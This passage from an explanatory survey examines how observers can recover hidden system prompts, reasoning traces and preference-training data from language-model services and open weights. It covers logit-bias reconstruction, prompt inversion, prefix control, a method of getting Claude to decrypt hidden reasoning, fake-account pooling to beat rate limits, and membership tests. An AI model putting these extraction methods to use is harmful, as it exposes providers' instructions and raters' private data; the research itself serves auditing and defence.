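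No commercial service returned complete lists of logits at the time. Several returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. The researchers could combine these two features to reconstruct the full list. After they reported this, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive. In 2025, Microsoft listed token probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure cloud service.

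### Recovering hidden prompts from probabilities

Hidden instructions influence token probabilities throughout a reply, including those of tokens the model does not choose. For example, a hidden instruction might raise the probability that the pharmacy assistant names the chain's own brand at a given point from 2% to 30%. An observer who reads only the text may see another word there and miss the change.

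Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a separate model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities recorded over many tokens of a reply. They relied on the same geometry as Carlini and colleagues, in which a few thousand numbers determine all the probabilities at each point, so they did not have to store the full lists. Their training data consisted of about two million prompts and the probabilities that each one produced.

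The table shows how often different methods recovered a prompt to Llama 2 Chat word for word. The text-only method comes from earlier work.

| Hidden prompts | Text only | Probabilities at the first token | Probabilities over 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 21.1% | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 3.2% | 60.5% |
| Conversational requests | 1.2% | 1.5% | 13.0% |

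Probabilities at a single point were no better than text overall, and much worse on requests for code. The advantage came from following them through the reply. Nazir and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to echo its prompt, so that information about some words appears only later in the reply. For example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable when the model wrote "fear". The columns also differ in method, so the difference in what the observer can see does not explain the whole gap.

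These prompts were ordinary user requests. The system messages that companies write to steer an assistant were much harder to recover. Each reconstruction received a score from 0 to 100 for how many words it shared with the original, with penalties for both missing and invented words. Reconstructions of ordinary prompts scored 89 or more for the first two kinds in the table and 66 for conversational requests. For two collections of system messages, the scores were 38 and 34, rising to 51 and 44 after extra training on 50 examples from each. Reconstructions with scores this low may reveal the subject of the instructions, but not their wording.

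Two further limitations reduce the threat to current services. Recovery rates were lower for the newer Llama 3 Instruct, at 33% for prompts of the familiar kind and 5% for conversational requests. The method also depends on training against the same target. A reconstruction model trained on Llama 2 did worse than the text-only method on all three kinds of prompt when applied to Mistral 7B.

The observer also needs far more probabilities than a typical API returns. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method would need about 4,600 for each token of the reply, but OpenAI's API returns at most 20. The observer could use logit bias to obtain the rest, and Nazir and colleagues noted in 2025 that some providers had deprecated this feature but not removed it. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, the observer received the logits directly.

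### Leakage through reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can contain information the model leaves out of its answer. In its trace for the ibuprofen question, the pharmacy assistant might write that it has been instructed to favour the chain's own brand, and then give advice that sounds neutral. A customer who could read the trace would learn of the instruction from one reply. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, full traces reduced the number of queries needed even more than logits did.

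*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) measured how often personal data reappear when a model writes out its reasoning. The study gave six models fictional details of eleven types, from names to credit card numbers, under a policy against repeating them. It then asked for the details either directly or with an instruction to think step by step, list the steps and give a final answer. It ran 100 trials for each type of data and counted a leak if the detail reappeared anywhere in the steps or the answer.

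| Model | Direct request | With written-out steps |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus | 45.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Average | 52.3% | 86.3% |

In six combinations of model and data type, leakage rose from below 10% with the direct request to above 80% with written-out steps. Llama 3.3, for example, went from revealing the social security number in 4% of trials to revealing it in all of them. Credit card numbers leaked least often, while names, job titles and similar details leaked almost every time.

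The 34-point increase does not show how much a provider would reveal by displaying a hidden trace, because the prompt asked the models to write their steps in the reply. The experiment therefore changed both the request and what an observer could see. Some of the additional leaks may be in the final answer, where an observer would see them even without the steps. Isolating the effect of the trace would require counting the leaks in the same saved reply with and without its reasoning, as *TUPLE-Bench* did with probabilities. Because of the provider's protection, o3 replied in 35% of cases that it could not share its internal reasoning.

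The data also came from the user's side of the same conversation, so a user who reads their own phone number in a trace learns nothing new. The danger is that other people will read it, for example in stored logs. Hidden instructions are different because they are meant to be kept from the user.

In another experiment, Ahrend and colleagues varied how many tokens the models could spend on reasoning. For most models, leakage rose once they could reason at all, then levelled off. The exception was o3, whose leakage rose from almost nothing at 138 tokens to 53% at 1,035, partly because the shorter limits cut off its replies.

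A provider could filter traces before showing them, but the filter has to suit the model. The researchers compared five detectors using a score that gives more weight to sensitive data and has a maximum of 1. The best detector for Llama 3.3 scored 0.998, while the best for DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.637. They suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long traces restate personal data in forms that detectors do not recognise.

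The study counts what text appears in a trace and does not test whether the trace describes how the model reached its answer. If an instruction about the chain's brand is quoted in the pharmacy assistant's trace, that is good evidence that the instruction exists, but weaker evidence that it changed the advice.

### What current services return

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shows API customers the full reasoning of its current models. In 2025, Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7 but only a summary for Claude 4 models, and told customers who needed more to contact its sales team.

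According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning of its current models. The newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field by default and, on request, a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also provides a summary on request, although some customers must first verify their organisation.

Both companies can return the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer cannot read it, but sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI discards this reasoning if the customer switches to another model family or organisation, and describes the rule as a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

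Token probabilities have become scarce too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for them whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so their customers get no token probabilities. It cannot be switched off in GPT-6.2 Astra either, so its customers presumably get none. Customers of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can switch reasoning off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API but ignores any request for token probabilities or logit bias and always returns exactly one answer.

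| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | no | no |
| Summary of the reasoning | on request | on request for the newest models |
| Token probabilities | only with reasoning off | not through its OpenAI-compatible interface |
| Length of the hidden reasoning | exact number of tokens | included in the number of billed tokens |
| Reason for a refusal or cut-off | can show that a content filter stopped the reply | can give a category for the refusal |

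It is less certain whether Google's models return token probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for them, and a reply confirmed that the OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support them. The thread covers an old model and only one interface, so it does not show whether Gemini 4 returns them.

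The fields that DeepSeek's own service returns matter less, because the company publishes the weights of models such as DeepSeek-R1. Ahrend and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter version on a single graphics processor. Anyone who runs the model themselves can read the whole trace, but not the hidden instructions in a service that a company has built on it.

Ordinary customers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models therefore no longer have the access used in the experiments with logits and full traces. Those experiments remain relevant to open-weight models, to auditors who negotiate more access, and to companies deciding what their own services will return. Summaries of the reasoning are harder to assess. Anthropic states that they preserve its key ideas, and those could include a hidden instruction.

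### Incidental signals

Some fields that providers added for billing or troubleshooting also reveal something about the pipeline. When Anthropic's newest models refuse a request, the reply may include a category for the refusal, such as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. When a reply from OpenAI ends early, it can show whether it hit the length limit or a content filter. These labels help honest customers fix their software, but they also make it somewhat clearer than a stock refusal would where in the pipeline the refusal arose. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that revealing which component refused a request can weaken a layered safeguard.

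The number of hidden reasoning tokens is another signal. OpenAI reports the exact figure, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Anthropic charges for hidden reasoning as part of the output, so a customer can estimate its length by subtracting the visible tokens from the billed output tokens. An empty reasoning field indicates that the model did some reasoning, because the field is missing when the model skips reasoning on a simple request.

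An observer may learn something about hidden instructions from the reasoning-token count if the instructions give the model more to consider. Suppose the pharmacy assistant uses an average of 400 reasoning tokens with the brand instruction and 300 without it, and individual counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200. One count reveals little, but by Wald's approximation, an observer who already knew both averages could use the counts from about 37 replies to tell whether the instruction is present, with a 1% error rate and without reading the replies.

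Response time carries some of the same information, because longer reasoning takes longer to generate, but it is noisier because it also depends on the network and server load. Neither *TUPLE-Bench* nor Carlini and colleagues included timing in their tests, so their results exclude anything an observer could learn from it.

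## What the observer is allowed to ask

The views compared so far differ in what a service returns. Access also depends on which requests the service accepts, and a limit on requests can matter far more than a field missing from the reply. Suppose the pharmacy's hidden instructions tell the assistant to end any answer that mentions a rival chain with an offer from the pharmacy's own shops. When customers ask about ibuprofen, the assistant mentions a rival in one answer out of 10,000. An observer who can only repeat the question will need 10,000 replies on average to see the offer. An observer with prefix control can write the start of an answer and have the model continue from it, so they can name a rival in that opening and see the offer in the next reply.

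*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) studies this difference mathematically. It separates prefix control from prefix observation, which is what the observer sees once the model reaches a given point in an answer.

### Answers as a tree

For a fixed prompt, all the answers a model could write form a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one possible token, so every point in the tree is a partial answer. A complete answer is a path from the root to a leaf.

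Every ordinary request starts at the root, and the model picks one branch after another at random according to its probabilities. An observer with prefix control can return to a partial answer and ask what comes next. Rege's results need only a weak form of this control, in which the observer starts at the root and can then extend any partial answer they have already tried by one token at a time.

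### The most a sampled answer can show

A service could return each answer together with the probability of every possible next token at every point along it. Rege proves that any view limited to a sampled answer is a processed form of this maximal view, so it cannot reveal anything the maximal view does not. For example, an observer with the maximal view could discard parts of it to get the text alone, the probabilities of the chosen tokens, or a list of the 20 most likely tokens.

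The theorem also covers a visible reasoning trace if the trace is treated as the start of the answer. Each visible candidate is a separate path from the root. The theorem does not cover reward scores, which come from another model, but a similar limit applies to them. An observer who reads every score still cannot distinguish two reward models that disagree only about answers the base policy never writes.

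### Why unreached branches stay hidden

Suppose an observer wants to know which of two equally likely models a service uses. The models give identical probabilities everywhere except in one region of the tree. Rege's argument then runs as follows:

1. Until an answer enters the region, both models give every step the same probability. An answer therefore enters the region with the same probability, R, under both.
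2. An answer that stays outside the region is equally likely under both models, and the probabilities shown along it are the same. It provides no evidence, however many fields the service returns.
3. After q requests, the chance that at least one answer has entered the region is at most q × R.
4. If none has, the observer can only guess, and will be right half the time.

The observer's chance of success is therefore at most 1/2 + qR/2. To be right two-thirds of the time, they need at least 1/(3R) requests. Choosing each request based on earlier replies does not help, because the observer would make the same choices with either model until an answer falls in the region.

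If the two versions of the pharmacy assistant behave identically except after mentioning a rival, R is 1/10,000 and the minimum is 3,334 requests.

### A hidden path of fifty steps

The minimum becomes very large when an answer must take many uncertain steps to reach the region. Rege illustrates this with models that contain a hidden path. In a simple case, there are two tokens and each answer is 50 tokens long. As long as the answer is on the path, the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. After one wrong step, both have a probability of 0.5 for the rest of the answer, so the observer learns nothing more about the path from it.

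If the paths of two such models differ only in the last step, an answer helps distinguish them only if its first 49 steps are all correct. This happens with probability 0.6⁴⁹, or about once in 74 billion answers. An observer who samples from the root therefore needs at least 25 billion requests to be right two-thirds of the time, even if the service shows the full probabilities.

With prefix control, the observer can find the path one step at a time. They request the first token 346 times and keep the one that appears more often. They then repeat this for each later token, using the tokens kept so far as the prefix. Each majority vote has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so all 50 are right with at least 95% probability. This takes 50 × 346 = 17,300 single-token requests. A sequential test, which ends each vote when one token leads by 17, needs fewer, about 4,200 on average.

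Each extra step on the path raises the minimum number of fresh answers needed by an observer who can only sample by two-thirds, while an observer who can control the prefix needs only one more vote and slightly more requests per vote. With 17,300 fresh answers, an observer without prefix control would typically get no further than about step 20, even with full probabilities.

Rege extends the result to a developer who wants to train a model with the KL-penalised objective described earlier. Suppose the only rewarded answer has a known opening of 30 tokens, then 20 unknown tokens, then one of two final tokens. The first 50 tokens form a hidden path with the same 0.6 probabilities. With prefix control, 6,051 requests to the base model and one to the reward function are enough to find the best policy with 95% confidence. With fresh sampling, the developer knows the opening but cannot make the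 model start from it. Finding even a nearly optimal policy with one reward request then takes at least three million requests to the base model in the hardest cases.

### Where fuller views matter again

When the observer can choose the prefix, the fields the service returns matter again. Recovering the whole hidden path takes 50 requests if the service reports the most likely next token, and 17,300 if it returns a random token. An observer who can submit complete answers and receive their exact probabilities needs 100 requests.

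The most likely token is not always informative, though. In Rege's other family of models, the same token is the most likely everywhere, and the secret is which token comes second. An observer who sees only the most likely token learns nothing about the secret, however many requests they send. With four tokens, the probabilities at an informative point are 50% for the leading token, 25% for the hidden one and 12.5% for each of the others. This resembles a hidden instruction that makes the pharmacy's brand name more probable without making it the most likely word.

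A tree of this kind with five levels has 31 informative points. The table compares it with the hidden path. The figure of 25 billion is a minimum for two-thirds success, and the other figures are enough for at least 95%.

| What the observer can choose and see | Hidden path, 50 steps | Branching tree, 5 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers with all probabilities | at least 25 billion | about 810 |
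| Chosen prefix, likeliest next token | 50 | impossible |
| Chosen prefix, one random next token | 17,300 | about 44,400 |
| Chosen prefix, all probabilities | 50 | 31 |

In the branching tree, an observer learns far more from sampling fresh answers and seeing all the token probabilities than from choosing the prefix and seeing only randomly sampled tokens. Even the least likely informative point appears in one of every 256 answers on average, so the observer can keep sampling until it appears, then read the probabilities there in a single visit. Rege writes that the richness of observations becomes a boundary "only after control has been granted", but this claim is too strong for secrets that ordinary sampling reaches easily.

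### Why measured leakage still depends on the view

Kaneko and Baldwin measured roughly tenfold or greater savings when they added fields, which is compatible with Rege's theorems. They stopped each attempt after 2,000 requests, so they succeeded only on targets that an observer could reach within that limit. Their observers could also rewrite the prompt, whereas Rege's theorems apply to a fixed prompt.

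The hidden path shows how both results can be true. About one answer in 99 gets the first nine steps right. An observer who sees all the probabilities can read off the tenth step from one such answer, so they need 99 answers on average. An observer who sees only the text needs about 85 such answers, or about 8,400 answers in total, to identify the tenth step with the same 0.1% error rate as before.

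At step 50, the fuller view still cuts the average wait by a factor of about 85, but only from about six trillion answers to 74 billion. Showing more fields therefore makes a large practical difference for secrets near the root, but almost none for secrets the observer couldn't realistically reach with either view.

### From constructed models to real ones

The reachability limit holds for any model that writes one token at a time, as long as the prompt stays the same. The size of the gap in the hidden-path example depends on features that real services may not have.

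An observer can usually change the prompt, and an answer that is rare under one prompt may be common under another. For example, a customer who asks which other chains sell ibuprofen will see the assistant mention a rival at once, without prefix control. The limit therefore protects a secret only if the observer is unlikely to try any prompt that makes the relevant answers common.

Some services also let customers set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. In the hidden-path example, a single reply would reveal the entire path. Temperature zero would not help with the branching tree, because the model would only repeat the leading token. Rege's theorems do not cover changes in temperature, because they assume the model samples every answer at its normal probabilities.

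Prefix control can also be less useful than in the example, where the observer finds the path because the correct token is slightly more likely at every step. If both tokens had a probability of 0.5 until the last step, the observer might have to try all 2⁴⁹ (about 563 trillion) partial answers. Prefix control is most useful to someone who already knows which opening to test, or who gets a hint at each step.

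Finally, two real models seldom behave identically outside one region. Training changes weights that affect many answers, so removing a preference record may slightly change replies to unrelated prompts. Hidden instructions can also influence unrelated replies, as the experiments with secret words and numbers showed. Even the pharmacy's instruction about rivals might slightly change answers that mention no rival. An output filter fits Rege's assumption better, because blocking certain phrases leaves all other answers unchanged. The figure of 25 billion proves that prefix control can make an enormous difference, but it is not an estimate for any commercial service.

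### Pre-filled answers and other control over the start

On a commercial service, the most direct form of prefix control is a pre-filled answer, where the customer writes the opening words and the model continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended this for skipping introductions and getting answers in a fixed format. Anthropic has since removed the feature from its newer models, and according to its *Prompting best practices*, Claude Mythos Preview and all models from Claude 4.6 onwards return an error if the request ends with a partial answer. Earlier models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, still accept one.

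Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough that most customers don't need the feature. For interrupted replies, it suggests quoting the unfinished text in the user's message and asking the model to continue. This is a weaker substitute for prefix control because the quoted text becomes part of the prompt. The model then starts a new answer, and its next-token probabilities may differ from those it would have after the same words in its own answer.

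Customers have also lost some smaller controls. They could require Claude Opus 5 to call a particular tool, such as a stock lookup, which partly determined how the reply began. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists this option as removed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to omit the temperature setting, and some values of the sampling settings cause an error.

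API customers are also restricted in how they can edit the earlier conversation, which they send back together with the model's encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer who edited this conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning, which Anthropic had deliberately hidden. Anthropic's software now rejects the request if the instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed, or removes the reasoning instead if the customer has chosen that option. This check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, but for four slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

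Other companies still allow pre-filled answers. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a test feature that lets customers supply the beginning of the answer and, when the model reasons first, the content of its reasoning. The same interface can return the probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position. An observer who could combine these options would have prefix control and a rich view, and could read the next step of the two-token hidden path from a single request. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes a similar feature for its Qwen models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has full prefix control over that copy.

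### Fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. A customer can use this to make the model often start its answers with an opening it rarely uses, then sample what follows. The results are harder to interpret than those from a pre-filled answer because the extra training may also change the continuation.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. On July 2, it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. They can keep using their fine-tuned models after that date, until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

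### Rate limits and pooled accounts

Providers also limit how many requests each customer can send. If a service allows 1,000 requests per minute, one account would need about 47 years to send the 25 billion requests from the hidden-path example, but less than 20 minutes to send the 17,300 that suffice with prefix control. The roughly one thousand requests that Kaneko and Baldwin needed with the answer alone would take about a minute. A rate limit like this does little to protect secrets that an observer can learn with so few requests.

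Observers can get around limits on individual accounts by using many accounts. Anthropic reports that companies that copy its models without permission often use thousands of fake accounts. With 5,000 accounts, the 25 billion requests would take about three and a half days. To make it harder to pool results across accounts, Anthropic has tied the encrypted reasoning of several recent models to the account that produced it. If an unrelated account sends that reasoning back, the software removes it before it reaches the model. Observers can still pool the visible text of the replies.

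Price is a separate limit, and extra accounts do not reduce it. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, 25 billion answers of 50 tokens would cost about $50 million, before any charge for the prompts or hidden reasoning. If the model accepted partial answers as input, the 17,300 single-token requests would cost about $4 at the same prices, including that input. Paying for 5,000 times as many samples would get an observer only about 17 steps further along the hidden path.

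## What released weights reveal about preference training

Rate limits, prices and withheld fields no longer constrain outside observers once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can compute the probability of any text and have the model continue any partial answer, as often as their hardware allows and without the developer knowing. The download usually omits other parts of the pipeline, such as hidden instructions and filters, so it mainly exposes the training.

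### The log-ratio between two releases

Some developers publish both the base model and the preference-trained version. An observer who has both can calculate the exact log-ratio of the probabilities they assign to a response, while customers of a closed service can at best estimate it from samples. The log-ratio times β equals the reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose preference training with β = 0.1 raises the natural logarithm of answer B's probability from −60 to −58 and lowers that of the dangerous answer D from −55 to −75. The log-ratios are 2 and −20. Multiplying their difference, 22, by β gives a reward gap of 2.2, so under the Bradley-Terry model a person would prefer B to D with 90% probability. Sampling could not reveal this gap in practice, because even the base model would write this exact version of D less than once in 10²³ attempts.

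For a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), an observer can use the log-ratios to calculate the reward the model learned for any answer to any prompt. After reinforcement learning, the log-ratios may only approximate the reward model's scores.

The reward a DPO model learned can differ from what the raters wanted. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* includes a test of ordinary DPO on three models of about three billion parameters. In 62.5% to 70.1% of held-out comparisons from two datasets, the log-ratio was higher for the answer people preferred. Some of the errors reflect disagreement among people, which no reward could predict.

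Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that DPO's implicit reward fitted the training comparisons about as well as a separate, explicit reward model did, but was less accurate on data unlike the training data, by 3% on average and 7% at worst across five tests. This is acceptable for auditing the model, because the log-ratio still describes what the model learned, mistakes included. But the log-ratio is only a rough guide to the raters' opinions, and a worse one for prompts far from those the raters saw.

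OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, was trained on 939,000 example answers, then on 378,000 preference comparisons with DPO, and finally on 29,900 problems with automatically checked solutions. To isolate the effects of the preference training, an observer needs the versions from just before and just after the second stage. Intermediate training checkpoints also help an attacker narrow down when the model learned something and from which data.

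### Recovering training examples

The log-ratio is most useful to someone who already has a prompt and an answer to test. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would produce its training examples without being given any part of them.

Chat models learn from text with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Developers usually introduce these markers after general pretraining, so the model associates them with the later, more carefully selected data. Researchers gave OLMo 2 only the opening markers of a user's turn, and it wrote a question and then an answer. They repeated this up to a million times.

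They then looked for the closest match to each result among the 939,000 example answers in OLMo 2's training data. A common way to measure the similarity of two texts is to count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Under a rule Google used for Gemini 2.5, a text counts as memorised if this similarity is above 0.9. By that measure, OLMo 2 had memorised almost nothing.

The researchers argued that string matching misses obvious copies. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same numbers, the same correct answer and nearly the same working, but different wrong options, and the string similarity was only 0.70. They therefore also used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding similarity of the two questions was 0.986. Using an embedding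 similarity threshold of 0.95, the researchers conservatively estimated that string matching undercounts the recoverable data by at least a factor of ten.

The factor depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by reading examples. A high similarity also does not prove that the model memorised a particular record. Many school mathematics problems are variations on a few standard forms, so a model that had never seen this dataset would also write some close matches. In samples of 1,000, the opening markers raised the average similarity to 0.892, from 0.857 with only the marker for the start of a document. Examples were more likely to reappear if the training data contained several versions of them, or if similar text had appeared earlier in training.

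A competitor cares less about exact copying than about whether the recovered data can train another model. Barbero and colleagues collected about 930,000 generated examples, filtered them with Gemini 2.5 and used them to train the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model. They trained a second copy on the original examples for comparison.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
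| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Less familiar facts (PopQA) | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5% | 59.2% |

The average score was 49.7% with the extracted data and 50.9% with the original. The researchers name instruction following as the exception to this close match, and suspect they recovered too few examples of that kind. Scores on competition mathematics also fell by almost a fifth.

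It is hard to tell how much of this success came from memorised examples, because training on a capable model's answers often works well even when the answers are new. Barbero and colleagues, however, conclude from the same overlap that a company training its model on another model's output may be training partly on the other company's original data.

The researchers found similar leakage after reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on mathematics questions with known solutions and reproduced some of those questions word for word. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards the model for its answers and does not explicitly train it to write the questions. Here they could compare the model with its base version, and they found that the probability of generating some questions exactly had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.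 At the higher probability, someone who draws 100,000 samples could plausibly get an exact copy.

Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" to mean any data that developers collect to steer a model, including mathematics and reasoning exercises. They recovered example questions and answers but did not try to recover OLMo 2's preference comparisons. Comparisons are harder to recover in full because each one also contains a rejected answer, which training makes the model less likely to write.

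### Testing for a known comparison

An observer who already has a comparison can try to find out whether it was in the training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested this on models trained with DPO and models trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that relies on a separate reward model.

For each answer, the researchers divided its probability after preference training by its probability before. The score for a comparison was this ratio for the preferred answer minus the ratio for the rejected one. The table shows the chance that a comparison from the training data scored higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Stack Exchange data rank answers to programming questions by votes, and the IMDB data rank positive film reviews above negative ones.

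| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

DPO trains the language model directly on the two answers in each comparison, which changes the probabilities it assigns to them. PPO uses the comparisons to train a reward model, then trains the language model only on its own answers and their scores. The comparisons can therefore influence the released weights only through those scores. PPO's low figures do not mean that training failed, since on Stack Exchange a reward model gave the PPO version of Mistral 7B an average score of −0.77, against −1.04 for the DPO version and −1.92 for the base model.

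The task mattered as much as the method. After training on a fifth of the data, Mistral 7B could tell preferred from rejected film reviews with over 90% accuracy. It had learned a general rule, and individual comparisons could add little more. Preferences between programming answers don't follow such a simple rule.

Keeping the exact base model private gives limited protection if a related model is public. When Feng and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model with the 3-billion-parameter model instead of its earlier version, the Stack Exchange result fell only from 0.907 to 0.882.

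The near-chance results for PPO apply to this test, which measures changes in the probabilities of two known answers. Reinforcement learning can leave other traces. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied training in which software checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems. They had the models from before and after this training answer each question several times, then compared how often the answers were correct and how far the probabilities had shifted.

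On the same scale, their method scored between 0.71 and 0.84, while methods that score a fixed text never exceeded 0.65. It worked best on questions where the model's success rate had changed or was still mixed, scoring from 0.77 to 0.94, and was close to guessing on questions that both versions always solved. When the researchers allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 questions outside the training data, they identified 7% to 15% of those inside it, so most individual records remain uncertain despite the overall scores.

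These models trained for up to 60 passes over a small set of questions, which gave them more opportunity to memorise than a single pass would. The method also needs an automatic check of each answer, so it does not apply directly to preference data. Still, the results show that a developer should not treat the PPO column as proof that reinforcement learning protects its data.

### What reward models memorise

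If PPO keeps the comparisons at one remove from the language model, the reward model is where to look for them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this with counterfactual memorisation, which compares reward models that trained on a comparison with reward models that did not:

memorisation = average P(correct choice) with the comparison in training − average P(correct choice) without it

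"Correct" here means the answer the rater chose. If reward models give that answer a probability of 0.95 after training on the comparison and 0.90 without it, the difference is 0.05, and they would have predicted the choice anyway. If the probability without it is 0.20, the difference is 0.75, and the models predict the choice almost entirely because they were trained on it.

The researchers trained 25 reward models on different parts of each of two public datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 comparisons) and Community Alignment (about 137,000). Each comparison was in the training data of 20 models and absent from the other five. They kept each rater's comparisons together so that a model could not learn a rater's taste from some of them and apply it to others left out of its training data.

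Strongly memorised comparisons were rare. For most comparisons, the reward models gave the rater's choice a high probability whether or not they had trained on that comparison. Weaker memorisation is probably common, though, because the models put 37% of unseen PRISM comparisons in the wrong order but fitted most of the ones they had trained on.

The researchers trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy on unseen data peaked after one. The extra passes encourage memorisation, but the researchers adjusted only about 2% of the parameters of a 1-billion-parameter model, which tends to reduce it. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results, with slightly more memorisation. The figures for single comparisons are also noisy, because the second average is estimated from only five models.

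The reward models had learned to favour long answers that do what the user asked. They handled unseen comparisons well when the rater's choice fit this pattern, but had to memorise many comparisons in which the rater preferred a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, some of the chosen answers in the most strongly memorised group were a single word. Memorisation was also higher when the rater had scored one answer far above the other. The researchers regard this as wasted capacity, since these are the easy cases.

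In Community Alignment, memorisation was high for raters with at most a secondary education. Almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment round meant to make the dataset more representative. The reward models were not given anyone's education level, but they did noticeably worse on these raters' comparisons unless those comparisons were in their training data.

Verhoeven and colleagues did not try to identify training records, but their results suggest that the records of raters with unusual preferences would be easiest to find, because those of raters who agree with everyone else blend into the general pattern. The raters with unusual preferences may belong to the groups that a developer made a special effort to include. An average over the whole dataset would hide their greater exposure.

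Calculating counterfactual memorisation requires the training data and 25 rounds of training, so an outsider cannot do it. A developer could use it to check which raters are exposed before releasing a reward model.

### Subtracting what anyone could guess

Because many preferences are obvious from the text, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* counts only the correct guesses that training adds, a measure it calls the memorisation advantage.

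Given both answers, the attacker predicts that the rater preferred the one with the higher log-ratio. The researchers measure how often this is right for comparisons in the training data and for comparisons outside it. They make the same two measurements for a base model that never learned from the preferences, using the probability of each answer in place of the log-ratio. The advantage is:

(trained − base, on training data) − (trained − base, on other data)

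Suppose the attacker correctly guesses 78% of the training choices with the trained model and 55% with the base model, a gain of 23 percentage points. For choices outside the training data, the attacker guesses 68% and 54% correctly, a gain of 14 points. Those 14 points come from what the trained model learned about people's preferences in general, and the remaining 9 are specific to the records it trained on.

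An attacker with a model trained by ordinary DPO for a single pass through the data would get more choices right per 100 than general learning explains: 9.8 more on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, 7.4 more on summaries of Reddit posts and 9.6 more on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers. With the paper's private version of DPO, the advantage was about one point or less.

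This figure measures something different from the 0.93 that Feng and colleagues reported, so it may be less mild than it looks beside theirs. Feng and colleagues tested whether a comparison was in the training data, with the preferred answer already known. The memorisation advantage concerns which answer the rater preferred, when the attacker already has the text. For a rater who judged answers about politics or health, that preference is usually more sensitive than the comparison's presence in the training data.

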